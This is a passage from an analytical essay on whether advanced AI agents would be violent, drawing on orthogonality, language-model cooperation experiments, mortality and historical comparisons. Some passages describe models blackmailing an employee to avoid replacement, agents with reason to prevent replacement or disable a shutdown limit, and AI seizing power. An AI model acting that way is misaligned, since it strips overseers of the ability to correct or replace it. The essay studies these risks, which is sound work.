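Clever people have also organised some of history's worst crimes. Eight of the fifteen men who met at Wannsee in 1942 to plan the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates. Pinker answers that they reasoned from false and hateful beliefs. That may be a fair reply about the Nazis, whose theories about race were nonsense, but it would not apply to an AI agent that had no false beliefs about people and simply did not value them.

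Pinker argues in *Better Angels* that reasoning leads to impartiality under two conditions. The reasoners have to care about their own well-being, and they have to live among others who can affect it and whose arguments they can understand. AI agents of similar strength might meet both conditions in their dealings with each other. A superintelligence would understand human arguments, but if people could do nothing to help or harm it, Pinker's argument would give it no reason to be impartial towards them.

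Singer's version does not depend on people being able to hit back, but it needs an agent that wants to justify itself and starts with the right kind of interests. An agent can be consistent, and so make no special exceptions for itself, without valuing anyone's welfare. An AI that wants only to make paperclips, as in Bostrom's example, could be impartial in this way. It would turn its own spare parts into paperclips as readily as it would turn people into them, and it would accept that any other paperclip-maker should do the same.

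### Whether intelligence brings good goals

The philosopher David Hume wrote in 1739 that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. On this view, reason helps us achieve our goals but does not determine them. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis applies the same idea to machines of any level of intelligence.

One argument for the thesis is that finding good outcomes takes the same skill as finding bad ones. In 2021, researchers at an American drug company had software that designed new medicines and penalised any molecule likely to be poisonous. For a security conference, they changed it to reward toxicity instead, which left its capabilities the same. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX.

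Some philosophers reject the thesis because they think there are moral truths that any sufficiently rational being would discover and act on. Singer has come to believe that there are such truths. If he is right, a superintelligence might work them out long before we do. But it would also have to be motivated by them, and psychopaths can know what other people call wrong without being much bothered by it. A defender of moral truth can reply that psychopaths don't really understand morality, and philosophers have not settled this.

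The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. It refutes the claim that a superintelligence must be kind because it is clever, but it doesn't imply that a system trained on human writing and human approval will have random goals. In people, intelligence and peaceful behaviour tend to go together, and the question is whether the reason for that would carry over to AI.

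### Clever people cooperate when it pays

In 2008, the economist Garett Jones analyzed 36 experiments, run at American universities between 1959 and 2003, in which students played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. At universities where the average score on the SAT entrance exam was 100 points higher, students cooperated about 5 to 8 percentage points more often.

That comparison could reflect other differences between universities. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) ran a better test. They gave people an intelligence test, put high scorers and low scorers in separate groups without telling them, and had each group play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Both groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but cooperation then rose among the high scorers and fell among the low scorers. This difference appeared only when the game was likely to last long enough to make cooperation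 worthwhile.

Players have more reason to cooperate when the game is likely to continue. Suppose two players get 2 points each if they both cooperate and 1 each if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. After each round, they play again with probability δ. If one player will cooperate until betrayed and then defect forever, the other can expect a total of 2/(1 − δ) points from always cooperating. Defecting gives 3 points now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 points and defecting 7.

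Intelligence helps people see this and stick to the plan. It does not seem to make them care more about their partners. In a single round with a stranger, a clever and selfish player defects. There is some evidence that thinking makes people less generous in such games. David Rand and colleagues found in 2012 that people who decided quickly gave more to a common pot than people who took their time. But when 21 laboratories repeated one of the experiments in 2017, they found essentially no effect of time pressure.

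### Reasoning and cooperation in language models

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) examines whether the title of Rand's paper, "Spontaneous giving and calculated greed", also describes AI. It compares ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

In their public goods game, each of four players has 100 points and can either keep them or put them all into a common project. The experimenters double the total in the project and divide it equally among the players. A contributor gets back 50 of the 100 points, and each of the other three players gains 50. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200 points, but a player is always 50 points better off keeping the points, whatever the others do.

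Li and Shirado asked each model to make this decision 100 times, and did the same with a prisoner's dilemma.

| Model, without and with reasoning | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

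The models in each pair may differ in other ways, so Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o think in steps. When it had to write out 15 steps before deciding, it contributed in only 33 per cent of trials. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect.

Reasoning also reduced one kind of punishment. GPT-4o almost always gave up some of its own points to penalise a player who had taken points from someone else, but o1 did so only 59 per cent of the time. The punishment results for DeepSeek and Claude were mixed.

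When four copies of GPT-4o played together for ten rounds, they earned 3,932 points on average, while four copies of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 did better than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less. The models were told about each new round only when it began, so they could not plan for a long relationship as Proto's players could.

Li and Shirado suggest that models' first responses are generous because developers train them to please people, and that reasoning techniques descend partly from programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. The poker explanation seems far-fetched. Reasoning models get much of their training on problems with a correct answer, and the textbook answer to a single prisoner's dilemma is to defect. In one GPT-4o trial, the last of the model's five planned steps was to "consider uncertainty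 and ensure self-interest", so its goal was already set. Claude reasoned at length and still cooperated nearly every time, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning inherently leads to greed.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game that people had played in an earlier study. Seven agents, all copies of the same model, played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent got 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and the experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared them out. The agents could also choose between a group with no penalties and one whose members could spend a token to take three from another member or to give another member one. The experimenters didn't tell the agents what their goal was.

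In the human study, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Llama 3.3, an ordinary model, contributed 18.7 and GPT-4o 13.7, while o1-mini contributed only 5.4. People punished more often than they rewarded, by a ratio of 1.66 to 1, but every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished anyone. That might leave a group of such models unable to stop a persistent cheat, but the experiment did not include one.

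Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the reasons the agents gave for their choices. Agents in groups that grew more cooperative appealed to the common good far more often, while agents in groups where cooperation collapsed talked more about game theory and free-riding. This doesn't quite explain the difference, because an agent that keeps its tokens will naturally give a selfish reason. Written reasoning may also become a poorer guide to what models are doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing down its reasoning than earlier Claude models could.

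The same data contain a result that does not fit the paper's title. Versions of o3-mini that reason for a short, medium or long time contributed an average of 9.3, 11.1 and 12.6 tokens respectively, so contributions rose with reasoning time. Yet the version that reasoned longest earned the least, about 37 tokens a round, which is less than the 40 that agents get if nobody contributes or punishes. It punished more than the others, and its contributions fluctuated. The researchers could afford only one run of that version, so the pattern may be due to chance.

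### When cooperation is the clever choice

Experiments on newer models suggest that the contrast between reasoning and ordinary models has faded. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. In one-round games, the recent models nearly always defected, whether they reasoned or not. Only GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

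The defection is less worrying than it sounds, because the researchers had told every model to maximise its own points. Tewolde and colleagues tested whether the models could work out how to cooperate when it served them, as Proto's high scorers did. They changed the rules of four games in ways that should make cooperation rational even for selfish players.

In one version, the same players met again with a probability of 0.8 after each round. In another, they met new partners each time but could see those partners' records. In a third, players could hand their decision to a mediator that, for example, cooperates only if every player has handed over theirs. In the last, players could sign binding contracts to pay each other depending on what they did. Such contracts can make cheating unprofitable, as in Salib and Goldstein's example of a seller and a buyer.

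The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, from 0 per cent if everyone defects to 100 per cent if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results of a simulation in which models that earned more points became more common.

| Rule | Equal mix of six models | After selection for high scores |
|---|---|---|
| One round, no extra rule | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
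| New partners, with their own records | 32% | Not tested |
| New partners, with fuller records | 23% | Not tested |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Selection for selfish success destroyed cooperation under the original rules but produced almost full cooperation under the new ones. GPT-4o did worst or close to worst under most of the new rules. It sometimes identified the best move but then chose at random to stay unpredictable. Some of its apparent generosity in Li and Shirado's games may therefore have been poor play.

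This matches the human evidence fairly well. Reasoning makes an agent more responsive to its incentives, so it improves cooperation when cooperating benefits the agent and undermines it otherwise. Contracts produced the best results, but they work only if somebody enforces them. In these games, the software enforced them automatically. Contracts between people and AI agents would depend on the courts and police, whose limits we have already seen, and a very capable agent would quickly notice when they could no longer enforce anything.

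The results on reputation were disappointing. In theory, a player who can see a stranger's record will reward good behaviour, and in one comparable study people gave somewhat more in such conditions than when they kept the same partner. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record. Giving the models more information about the partners' own past partners made the results worse. AI agents that trade with thousands of strangers would depend heavily on reputation, so this weakness could matter more than the others.

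Longer memory can also make models less cooperative. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see. Models that reasoned cooperated less as they saw more rounds, because they retaliated systematically. Without reasoning, some models behaved erratically. In one game, Llama 4 Scout cooperated every time with no history, almost never with one or two rounds, 99 per cent of the time with three, and never with five. But in the Hobbesian simulation by Dai and colleagues, longer memory helped agents to stop fighting.

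Some failures to cooperate are not caused by incentives. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested models that were told to cooperate and could help another agent without losing anything. Some withheld help anyway, and more capable models were sometimes worse. Their private notes showed that they had come to see the task as a competition. A very small reward for helping fixed the problem in models that understood the task. It is reassuring that such a small reward worked, but an agent that needs a reward to help when it has nothing to lose is not showing much concern for others.

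Whether a model cooperates seems to depend as much on which company trained it as on how well it reasons. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven companies on 38 games. The models were similarly good at games of coordination and competition, but differed greatly in the prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's models cooperated between 69 and 72 per cent of the time, and Google's between 8 and 57 per cent. This roughly fits the orthogonality thesis, since models of similar skill treated their partners quite differently.

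The models also differed in how they ended a ten-round game. Some defected throughout. Some cooperated until the last round and then defected, as a purely selfish player would if it expected its partner to trust it until then. Others cooperated to the end, although their partner had no later round in which to reward them.

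## Mortality and length of life

People know that they will die but rarely know when, unlike the players in a ten-round game, who know which round is the last. How long people expect to live may affect how violent they are. Someone who expects many more years has more to lose in a fight and more time to benefit from a partner's goodwill. Fear of death may make people cautious, although some psychologists believe it makes them hostile. Death also removes tyrants and people who remember past wrongs. AI agents do not age as people do, and it is unclear what would count as death for a program that its owner can copy, pause or replace with a newer version.

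### Whether life was cheap

In *A History of Violence* (The New Republic, 2007), Pinker credited the political scientist James Payne with the idea that people value life less and have fewer qualms about hurting others when pain and early death are common, and that they came to value life more as technology made lives longer and better. According to the Future of Freedom Foundation's review, Payne's own book, *A History of Force*, mostly makes a different argument, that people gradually learn that force is a bad way to get what they want.

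In 1997 the psychologists Margo Wilson and Martin Daly proposed a more self-interested version, arguing that young men who do not expect to live long take bigger risks for quick gains in money and status because they may not be around to enjoy slower ones. They compared Chicago's 77 neighbourhoods between 1988 and 1993. Male life expectancy ranged from about 54 to 77 years, and the homicide rate from 1.3 to 156 per 100,000 people a year. Homicide rates were higher where life expectancy was lower, with a correlation of −0.88, which is extremely strong for social data. Wilson and Daly excluded homicide as a cause of death when they calculated life expectancy, because murders would otherwise have lowered it directly.

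That precaution removes only the most direct kind of reverse causation. Violence can also shorten lives by causing stress, keeping people indoors, and driving away doctors and shops. Healthy people with money tend to leave violent neighbourhoods, which lowers life expectancy there. Poverty and drugs could also cause both the violence and the early deaths.

*Economic Inequality, Life Expectancy, and Interpersonal Violence in London Neighborhoods* (McLaughlin and Pound, 2024) looked for the same pattern in 533 London wards, using police records of violent crime and ambulance records of assaults. Male life expectancy correlated at about −0.57 with both, and it remained the strongest predictor after allowing for income, inequality and female life expectancy. In the model of police records, a ward where men lived 1 per cent (about ten months) longer had roughly 8 per cent less violent crime. The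 study did not remove homicides from the life expectancy figures, but this makes little difference because only about 250 of the 250,000 recorded offences were homicides. The other kinds of reverse causation remain possible.

Differences in lifespan also seem unlikely to matter this much to someone who was simply calculating. Suppose one young man has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in the next year and another has a 1 in 200 chance. If they are otherwise equally patient, the risk of death reduces the value of next year's gains by 0.1 per cent for the first man and 0.5 per cent for the second. If short lives do cause violence, it is probably because people who see others die young develop a general habit of taking what they can now. An AI agent would not have evolved such a habit, though it might copy one from human writing.

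The history of England fits the theory badly. Life expectancy at birth mostly stayed between 30 and 40 years from the reign of Elizabeth I to the early nineteenth century, by which time murder was already almost as rare as it is now. In the 1960s and 1970s, crime rose in most Western countries even though people were living longer. Longer lives may have helped keep violence low in the twentieth century, but they cannot have started the decline.

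### Reminders of death

Hobbes put fear of death first among the passions that incline people towards peace. But according to terror management theory, which social psychologists developed in the 1980s, people cope with knowing they will die by clinging to their culture's beliefs, and a reminder of death makes them defend those beliefs more fiercely.

*Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes the usual experiment on reminders of death. Participants write about their own death or a neutral topic such as watching television, do a distracting task, and then rate essays for or against their country. Those who wrote about death typically favour the patriotic essay more strongly. In a 1998 experiment by Holly McGregor and colleagues, participants who wrote about death also gave more hot sauce to a stranger who had attacked their political views, knowing that the stranger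 disliked spicy food. Tom Pyszczynski and colleagues reported in 2006 that Iranian students thought better of a fellow student who supported suicide attacks on Americans after they were reminded of death.

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing such effects. Treger and colleagues failed to find them in new experiments. *No significant effect of mortality salience on unconscious ethnic bias* (Otsubo and Yamaguchi, 2023) reports that thinking about death did not change 895 Japanese adults' unconscious bias between Japanese and Korean surnames. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) pooled 64 results on whether the effect of a reminder of death depends on which social norm people have in mind. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations, but after correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results, it fell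 to somewhere between −0.36 and 0.15, so even its direction was uncertain.

*Managing the terror of publication bias* (Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review, covering between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis. Its statistical corrections gave conflicting results. Chen and colleagues conclude that some of the effects are real and many may be spurious, and they advise researchers to expect a correlation of about 0.18. With an effect that small, a person who had just thought about death would react more strongly than someone in the comparison group about 60 per cent of the time. A study would need about 240 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and most existing studies were too small. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) suggests that the review may be the end of terror management theory.

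Hot sauce and essay ratings are also weak evidence about murder. Fourteenth-century villagers were often reminded of death, so the effect, if real, might help explain why they were quick to fight, but nobody has shown this. The theory is even less relevant to AI. An agent might avoid deletion only because it has a task to finish, like the one that has to deliver the coffee. The threat of destruction could then deter it without making it more hostile to outsiders.

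### Patience and the length of a relationship

Thompson argues that a superintelligence would be patient because, with backups, it would have no natural lifespan. Nearly all of its existence would lie in the future, so it would give later gains far more weight than a mortal would.

A repeated prisoner's dilemma can show how patience affects cooperation. In each round, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. This requires δ to be at least 0.5.

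A player gains from future rounds only if they happen, so the effective discount factor is the player's patience multiplied by the probability that the relationship continues. An agent with a patience of 0.99 and a 0.4 chance after each round of meeting the same partner again has an effective factor of 0.99 × 0.4, or about 0.40. It expects 4.97 points from cooperating and 5.66 from defecting, so it defects. A much less patient agent, with a patience of 0.8 but a 0.9 chance of another round, has a factor of 0.72. It expects 10.7 points from cooperating and 7.6 from defecting, so it cooperates.

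An agent's incentive to treat a partner well depends on how long their relationship lasts, whereas Thompson's argument is about the agent's lifespan. A restaurant beside a famous cathedral can stay open for a century and still serve terrible food, because few of its customers will ever come back. Similarly, an AI agent could run forever and meet most of its partners only once.

A long life doesn't guarantee patience. If a company trains an agent to maximise this quarter's sales, the agent may care nothing about the next quarter, even if its files last for centuries. An agent can also care about what happens after its own end. People plant oak trees and write wills, and an agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible would care about the ones that other machines made after it was deleted.

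Even in a lasting relationship, cooperation is only one possible outcome. Two players who each expect the other to defect will both keep defecting, however patient they are. Pinker observes that repeated play can turn into feuding when both sides are overconfident and biased in their own favour. If players respond to any betrayal with permanent retaliation, an accident can also start a feud. When a network fault makes one cooperative move in a hundred look like a betrayal, two such players have only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through fifty rounds without a feud. A feud between people might end when one of them died, but two ageless agents could continue theirs indefinitely.

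### What would count as an AI agent's death

When a person dies, their body stops working, their memories disappear, and they can no longer pursue goals. For an AI agent, these losses can happen separately. Gibson (2023), in *Synthesizing Methuselah*, distinguishes being ageless from being immortal. In Greek myth, Tithonus could not die but grew ever older and more decrepit. An AI would be roughly the opposite, since it could avoid decay by moving to new hardware, but somebody could still destroy it. Gibson thinks that a small change to an AI's code would leave it the same individual, while a large enough change might produce a different one.

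As far as violence is concerned, an agent's death is whatever loss it would treat as final, which depends on what it values. An agent that wanted only to eradicate malaria might accept the deletion of one running copy if another carried on, much as a honeybee dies stinging a bear while the hive survives. But if its developers retrained it to work on tuberculosis instead, it would stop pursuing the only thing it had wanted, even though every chip kept running. For an agent that valued its own memories, ending a session without saving them would be death, even if the company stored the model for a hundred years.

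These two agents would have very different amounts to lose. The first would risk little in a fight if it had good backups. The second might have only an afternoon left, whatever it did. Thompson's argument from backups would not apply to the second agent. It would also have even less reason than Wilson and Daly's young men to consider the long term.

Pausing an agent may hardly be a threat. A twenty-year prison sentence takes perhaps a third of a man's adult life, but an agent that doesn't mind when its goal is achieved would lose nothing from a twenty-year pause. It could leave a copy dormant until the people investigating it had retired. A pause would hurt an agent that was competing with others, because its rivals would have twenty years to get ahead.

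Copying an agent could make retaliation weaker or stronger. If one copy cheats a supplier, the supplier can retaliate against the other copies only if it recognises them. But if everyone treats the copies as one agent, a single betrayal puts thousands of relationships at risk. Few human cheats have faced a loss on that scale, so copies that shared a reputation, and cared about it, might be unusually trustworthy.

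Payne's idea raises a different worry, that an agent whose owner deletes thousands of its copies every day might come to treat both deletion and human death as trivial. A model trained on human writing would have learned that people have no backups, but that might not affect how it treats their deaths.

### A model that expects to be replaced

AI companies release new models every few months, so a model that could in principle run forever may have a very short working life. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That makes retirement more like a pause than a death, but a model in storage can't maintain its relationships or receive what it was promised in deals.

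A short service life undermines cooperation less when the model meets its partners often. Suppose the model has a 0.4 chance of still being in service a month from now. If it meets a partner once a month, the chance of another meeting, which acts as its discount factor, is about 0.4, and it defects. With a partner it meets every day, that chance is about 0.97 each time, easily high enough that the model does better by cooperating.

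Self-interest is a weaker reason for honesty when an agent knows exactly when it will be retired. An agent that knows it will make exactly thirty more deals has no selfish reason to be honest in the last one, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Its partner can work this out and will cheat in the thirtieth deal too. Neither then has a selfish reason to be honest in the twenty-ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal. People seldom follow this logic all the way, and some language models cooperated to the end of their ten-round games. Still, a company that tells a model its retirement date should not rely on the model's self-interest to keep it honest.

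Human organisations partly solve this problem by outliving their members. A bank's customers can trust it even if the clerk retires next week, because the bank will remain and could lose their business. An AI agent could have a similar reason to behave well if it cared about its successor. Suppose the newer version takes over the relationship, and partners hold it responsible for what the older one did. Suppose also that the original agent values gains only a fraction *s* as much after each replacement. With the earlier numbers, the agent's effective factor is 0.99 × (0.4 + 0.6*s*), which reaches 0.5 when *s* is about 0.18. The agent therefore has to care only a little about its successors to prefer cooperation.

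If the next version has opposing goals, *s* is zero or negative, and the agent has a reason to grab what it can before it is replaced, or to prevent the replacement. Anthropic tested something like this in 2025 with a variation on its blackmail scenario, in which the employee said that the new model would share the old one's goals. The models blackmailed him much less often, but some still did. Those that did may have been imitating how characters in stories react to such threats, and reasoning about successors would not prevent that.

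### Rulers who never die

No one in the Soviet Union had been able to remove Stalin from power, but he died of a stroke in March 1953, at the age of 74. Within a month, his successors announced an amnesty that freed about a million prisoners, and in July an armistice ended the fighting in Korea, which he had been content to prolong.

To measure the effect of a ruler's death, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared successful assassinations with attempts that failed, often by luck. Autocracies whose leader was killed were about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy than those whose leader survived. Natural deaths seem to change less. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found that the regime survived in 92 per cent of the 79 cases in which a dictator died in office between 1946 and 2014. But a surviving regime can still change course,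 as China's did within a few years of Mao's death.

A ruler's death can also start a war. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell found that in Europe between 1000 and 1799, the natural death of a monarch raised the risk of civil war, though by less where the eldest son inherited automatically. A ruler that did not age would at least spare its subjects fights over succession.

The deaths of ordinary people also have mixed effects on violence. They end some grudges, although feuding families teach theirs to their children. They also remove the people who remember how terrible the last war was. An ageless AI agent could continue to hold a grudge and to remember how terrible a war was, unless somebody edited its memory.

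Gibson worries about an AI dictator that never dies, whether it is cruel or kind. Such a ruler might also face more violence early in its rule. People who hate an ageing tyrant can wait for him to die, as many Spaniards did until Francisco Franco died of natural causes in 1975. Opponents of an ageless ruler would not have that option, so they would have more reason to rebel at once, and the ruler would have more reason to crush them early.

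AI could also preserve the wishes of human rulers. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that a dominant institution could use AI to pursue the same values for millions of years or more. A founder who dies normally leaves writings, which later generations reinterpret to suit themselves. An AI system that held the founder's values in detail could apply them to new cases, and its operators could compare stored copies to catch any drift. If AI systems also did the work of soldiers and officials, the institution would not depend on people who might change their minds.

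Their argument requires that no outside power can overthrow the institution. A reader of the newsletter published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, asked whether several undying institutions with conflicting values might fight until one wiped out another. Something like natural selection would then continue, and no set of values would be safe. This is a fair objection to the idea that the future would be fixed, but it is hardly reassuring about violence, because humans would have to live through the fighting and the last institution left would have no rivals.

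### Artificial mortality

Gibson considers whether designers should make advanced AI systems mortal. They would build into each system's core code an instruction to shut it down irreversibly at some point. The date could depend on when the system first started or how many operations it had performed, or it could be arbitrary. If every other safeguard failed and an AI seized power, the shutdown would still end its rule.

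He sees several ways this could go wrong. The AI might remove the instruction, build successors without it, or copy itself shortly before the deadline. The limit would also end the life of a good AI, even a morally perfect one. If designers imposed the limit on only some systems, those systems might resent it and turn on the people responsible.

His main objection is moral and assumes that the AI matters as much as a person does. He compares the limit to altering an embryo so that the child will live for 40 years instead of 80, and thinks it would be even worse to impose death on a being that would not otherwise have to die of old age. He also considers whether endless life might harm the AI, for example through boredom, and finds little reason to think it would. He concludes that a limit would be prudent, but that this does not justify the harm. Someone who doubts that AI systems have moral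 status can dismiss this objection, but the practical objections would still apply.

A fixed lifespan would also create the same dangerous incentives as a known retirement date. An agent would have a final interaction, after which it could not be punished for defecting, and a reason to disable the mechanism that enforces the limit. In the film *Blade Runner* (1982), a company gives its artificial humans a four-year lifespan as a safeguard, and one of them kills the company's founder after learning that the founder cannot extend it.

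A random date would avoid some of this. If the clock had a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping the agent after each round, an agent with a patience of 0.99 would still have an effective patience of about 0.989, above the 0.5 it needs to cooperate in the game with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1. Larger temptations would require a longer life. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each trade brings 3, while an attack brings 5,000 but ends the trading. Even a perfectly patient agent would need a clock that allowed at least 1,667 trades on average. A clock that slow might be of little use against a tyrant.

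Without killing an ageless agent, societies can also limit what it may own or control. Medieval lords collected fees when a tenant died and his heir took over the land. A monastery never died, so once it acquired land, the lord lost those fees for good. In 1279 Edward I of England banned transfers of land to monasteries, and later kings sold exemptions. A modern law could make an AI agent's authority lapse every few years unless people chose to renew it. The agent would then have a reason to keep their goodwill, as long as they were strong enough to refuse renewal.

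## Which past cases AI should be compared with

It seems quicker to find past events that resemble the arrival of powerful AI and count how often they ended in violence than to examine the causes of peace one at a time. Kurzweil did something like this when he treated AI as the next stage in the history of societies that were growing safer, and so did Wiblin when he compared humans with the people whom American settlers drove off their land. Each chose a reference class, the group of past cases used to estimate a probability for a new one, and their choices led to opposite forecasts.

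Predictions based on how similar past cases turned out are often more accurate than expert judgement. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman helped to write a school curriculum in Israel, and his team guessed that it would take 18 to 30 months. He then asked the most experienced member how similar teams had done. About 40 per cent had given up, and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight. This method is harder to apply to AI because people don't agree on which past cases are similar to it, whereas Kahneman's team agreed on which teams were similar to theirs.

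### Why one event can have several probabilities

Suppose that 5 per cent of the trains on a line run late, rising to 20 per cent on Friday evenings and 60 per cent in snow. A passenger waiting on a snowy Friday evening could defend any of these numbers as the chance that her train will be late, because it belongs to all three groups. The record of snowy Friday evenings would be the best guide, but there may have been only two since the line opened.

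The English logician John Venn described this problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis, and we can't tell from these figures whether he should go. If each figure came from 1,000 people and only 50 people were in both groups, both figures could be correct whether all 50 recovered or all 50 got worse.

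The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who worked on the problem in the 1930s, advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This works for the passenger, who should probably use the figure for snow. It does not help John Smith's doctor, because neither of Smith's classes contains the other, and Reichenbach could only recommend collecting more data on English people with tuberculosis. Nobody can collect more data for AI, because the narrowest class, the arrival of a superintelligence, has no members. A wider class, such as newcomers who are more capable than the inhabitants, includes both Spaniards in Mexico and rats on Pacific islands.

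The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every useful account of probability has a version of this problem, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. Someone who thinks of probability as a physical tendency has to say which features of the situation produce the tendency. Someone who thinks of it as the support that evidence gives to a claim has to say which evidence. The accounts that avoid the problem give no guidance, because they let people believe almost anything as long as their probabilities are consistent with each other. Hájek himself thinks a probability is always relative to some condition. If he is right, the question "How likely is AI to be violent?" has no answer until someone specifies the condition.

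### Four comparisons and their forecasts

Most historical arguments about AI use one of four classes.

| Past cases | Usual outcome | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| One society over several centuries | Private violence became rare | AI agents join a society that stays fairly safe |
| Unequal human groups at first contact | The weaker group lost land and many lives, but usually survived | Humans lose control and many may die |
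| Humans and other species | Many large animals died out, and people bred a few species in huge numbers | Human survival depends on whether people are useful or in the way |
| Organisations and individuals | Organisations gained great power, and people went on living under them | AI controls a lot, and most people survive |

The first comparison is between AI agents and a new generation of people. Old people are physically weaker than the young, do less paid work and own a lot of property, yet the young seldom rob them. Barnett thinks developers will train AI agents on human culture and shape them to fill roles that people now fill, so the agents will join society much as young people do, not as invaders. But young people also love their parents and expect to grow old themselves. An AI agent may have neither reason to be kind, although Assadi argues that useful AI agents would expect to become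 obsolete, which is similar to expecting to grow old.

First contact between unequal groups has often gone very badly for the weaker side. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, had a law against killing that their tradition traced back many generations. In 1835 about 900 Māori with guns landed on the islands. The Moriori debated whether to fight and decided to offer peace and share what they had. The newcomers killed some 300 of them and enslaved the rest. Of about 1,700 Moriori, only 101 were alive in 1862. The two peoples were close relatives, so neither shared ancestry nor peaceful customs were enough to protect the Moriori.

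Other encounters did not end in conquest. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in 1854, but no foreign power conquered it, and within fifty years it had a modern navy. Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion in 1896. Disease caused many of the deaths in the Americas, and AI does not carry infections, though it might help someone design a virus. Conquerors also relied heavily on local allies. When Hernán Cortés besieged the Aztec capital in 1521, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and many tens of thousands of indigenous troops who wanted to overthrow the Aztecs. This may apply well to AI, since rival companies and states could each help an AI agent against the others.

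### Conquest by societies that were becoming safer

The first two classes overlap, because many of the conquerors came from countries where violence was falling. Homicide in England was already low when British settlers reached Tasmania in 1803. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived on the island. Thirty years later, after a guerrilla war and outbreaks of disease, the colonial government moved the last two hundred or so to a smaller island, where most died. The European great powers avoided war with each other from 1871 to 1914, but between 1904 and 1908 German troops in what is now Namibia killed most of the Herero and about half of the Nama. They killed many by driving them into the desert or working them to death in camps.

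The homicide rates of London and Berlin do not include the people Europeans killed in their colonies. The causes that made Europeans safer worked among people whom European courts protected, and those courts mostly ignored outsiders. In New South Wales, Aboriginal people could not give evidence because judges held that they could not swear a Christian oath. In 1838 stockmen murdered at least 28 Aboriginal people at Myall Creek. A jury acquitted the accused within about twenty minutes. The government could hang seven of them after a second trial only because a white witness was willing to testify, and many colonists were outraged that it hanged anyone.

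Peace at home may have made conquest easier. A government that does not have to fight its own nobles can send its soldiers overseas, and a rich trading country can pay for ships. So Kurzweil's class of cases and Wiblin's cover the same societies in the same decades, but with different victims.

### Farmed animals, horses and companies

The treatment of animals is an even more extreme case of safety that extends only to some groups. Britain passed one of the first modern laws against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and Pinker counts the campaign for animal rights among the advances in *Better Angels*. Yet people killed roughly 8 billion land animals for food in 1961 and now kill more than 80 billion a year, according to the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization. The number killed per person has risen from fewer than three a year to about ten. Most of these animals are chickens, and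 most of those live their short lives in crowded sheds. If animals count as victims, total violence has increased greatly during the long peace.

In those decades, farmers learned to raise chickens cheaply, shoppers got richer, and few shoppers ever saw a slaughterhouse. People did not become crueller, and their sympathy for animals grew, though mostly for dogs and whales. This is evidence against the idea that a society's concern automatically widens to cover everyone the society affects.

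The comparison with farm animals is weaker as a forecast of what AI would do to humans, because AI agents would not eat people and would have little reason to breed them. Humans can also sign contracts, and developers can to some extent choose what AI is like, whereas chickens can do neither with farmers. Horses may be the better comparison for a world in which machines do all the work. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, and about 3 million in 1960. Tractors and lorries replaced them, and their owners, without any hostility towards them, stopped breeding them and sent many to slaughter. However, horses owned nothing and could not vote, so the comparison is evidence only of what happens to workers without property or rights when their labour loses its value.

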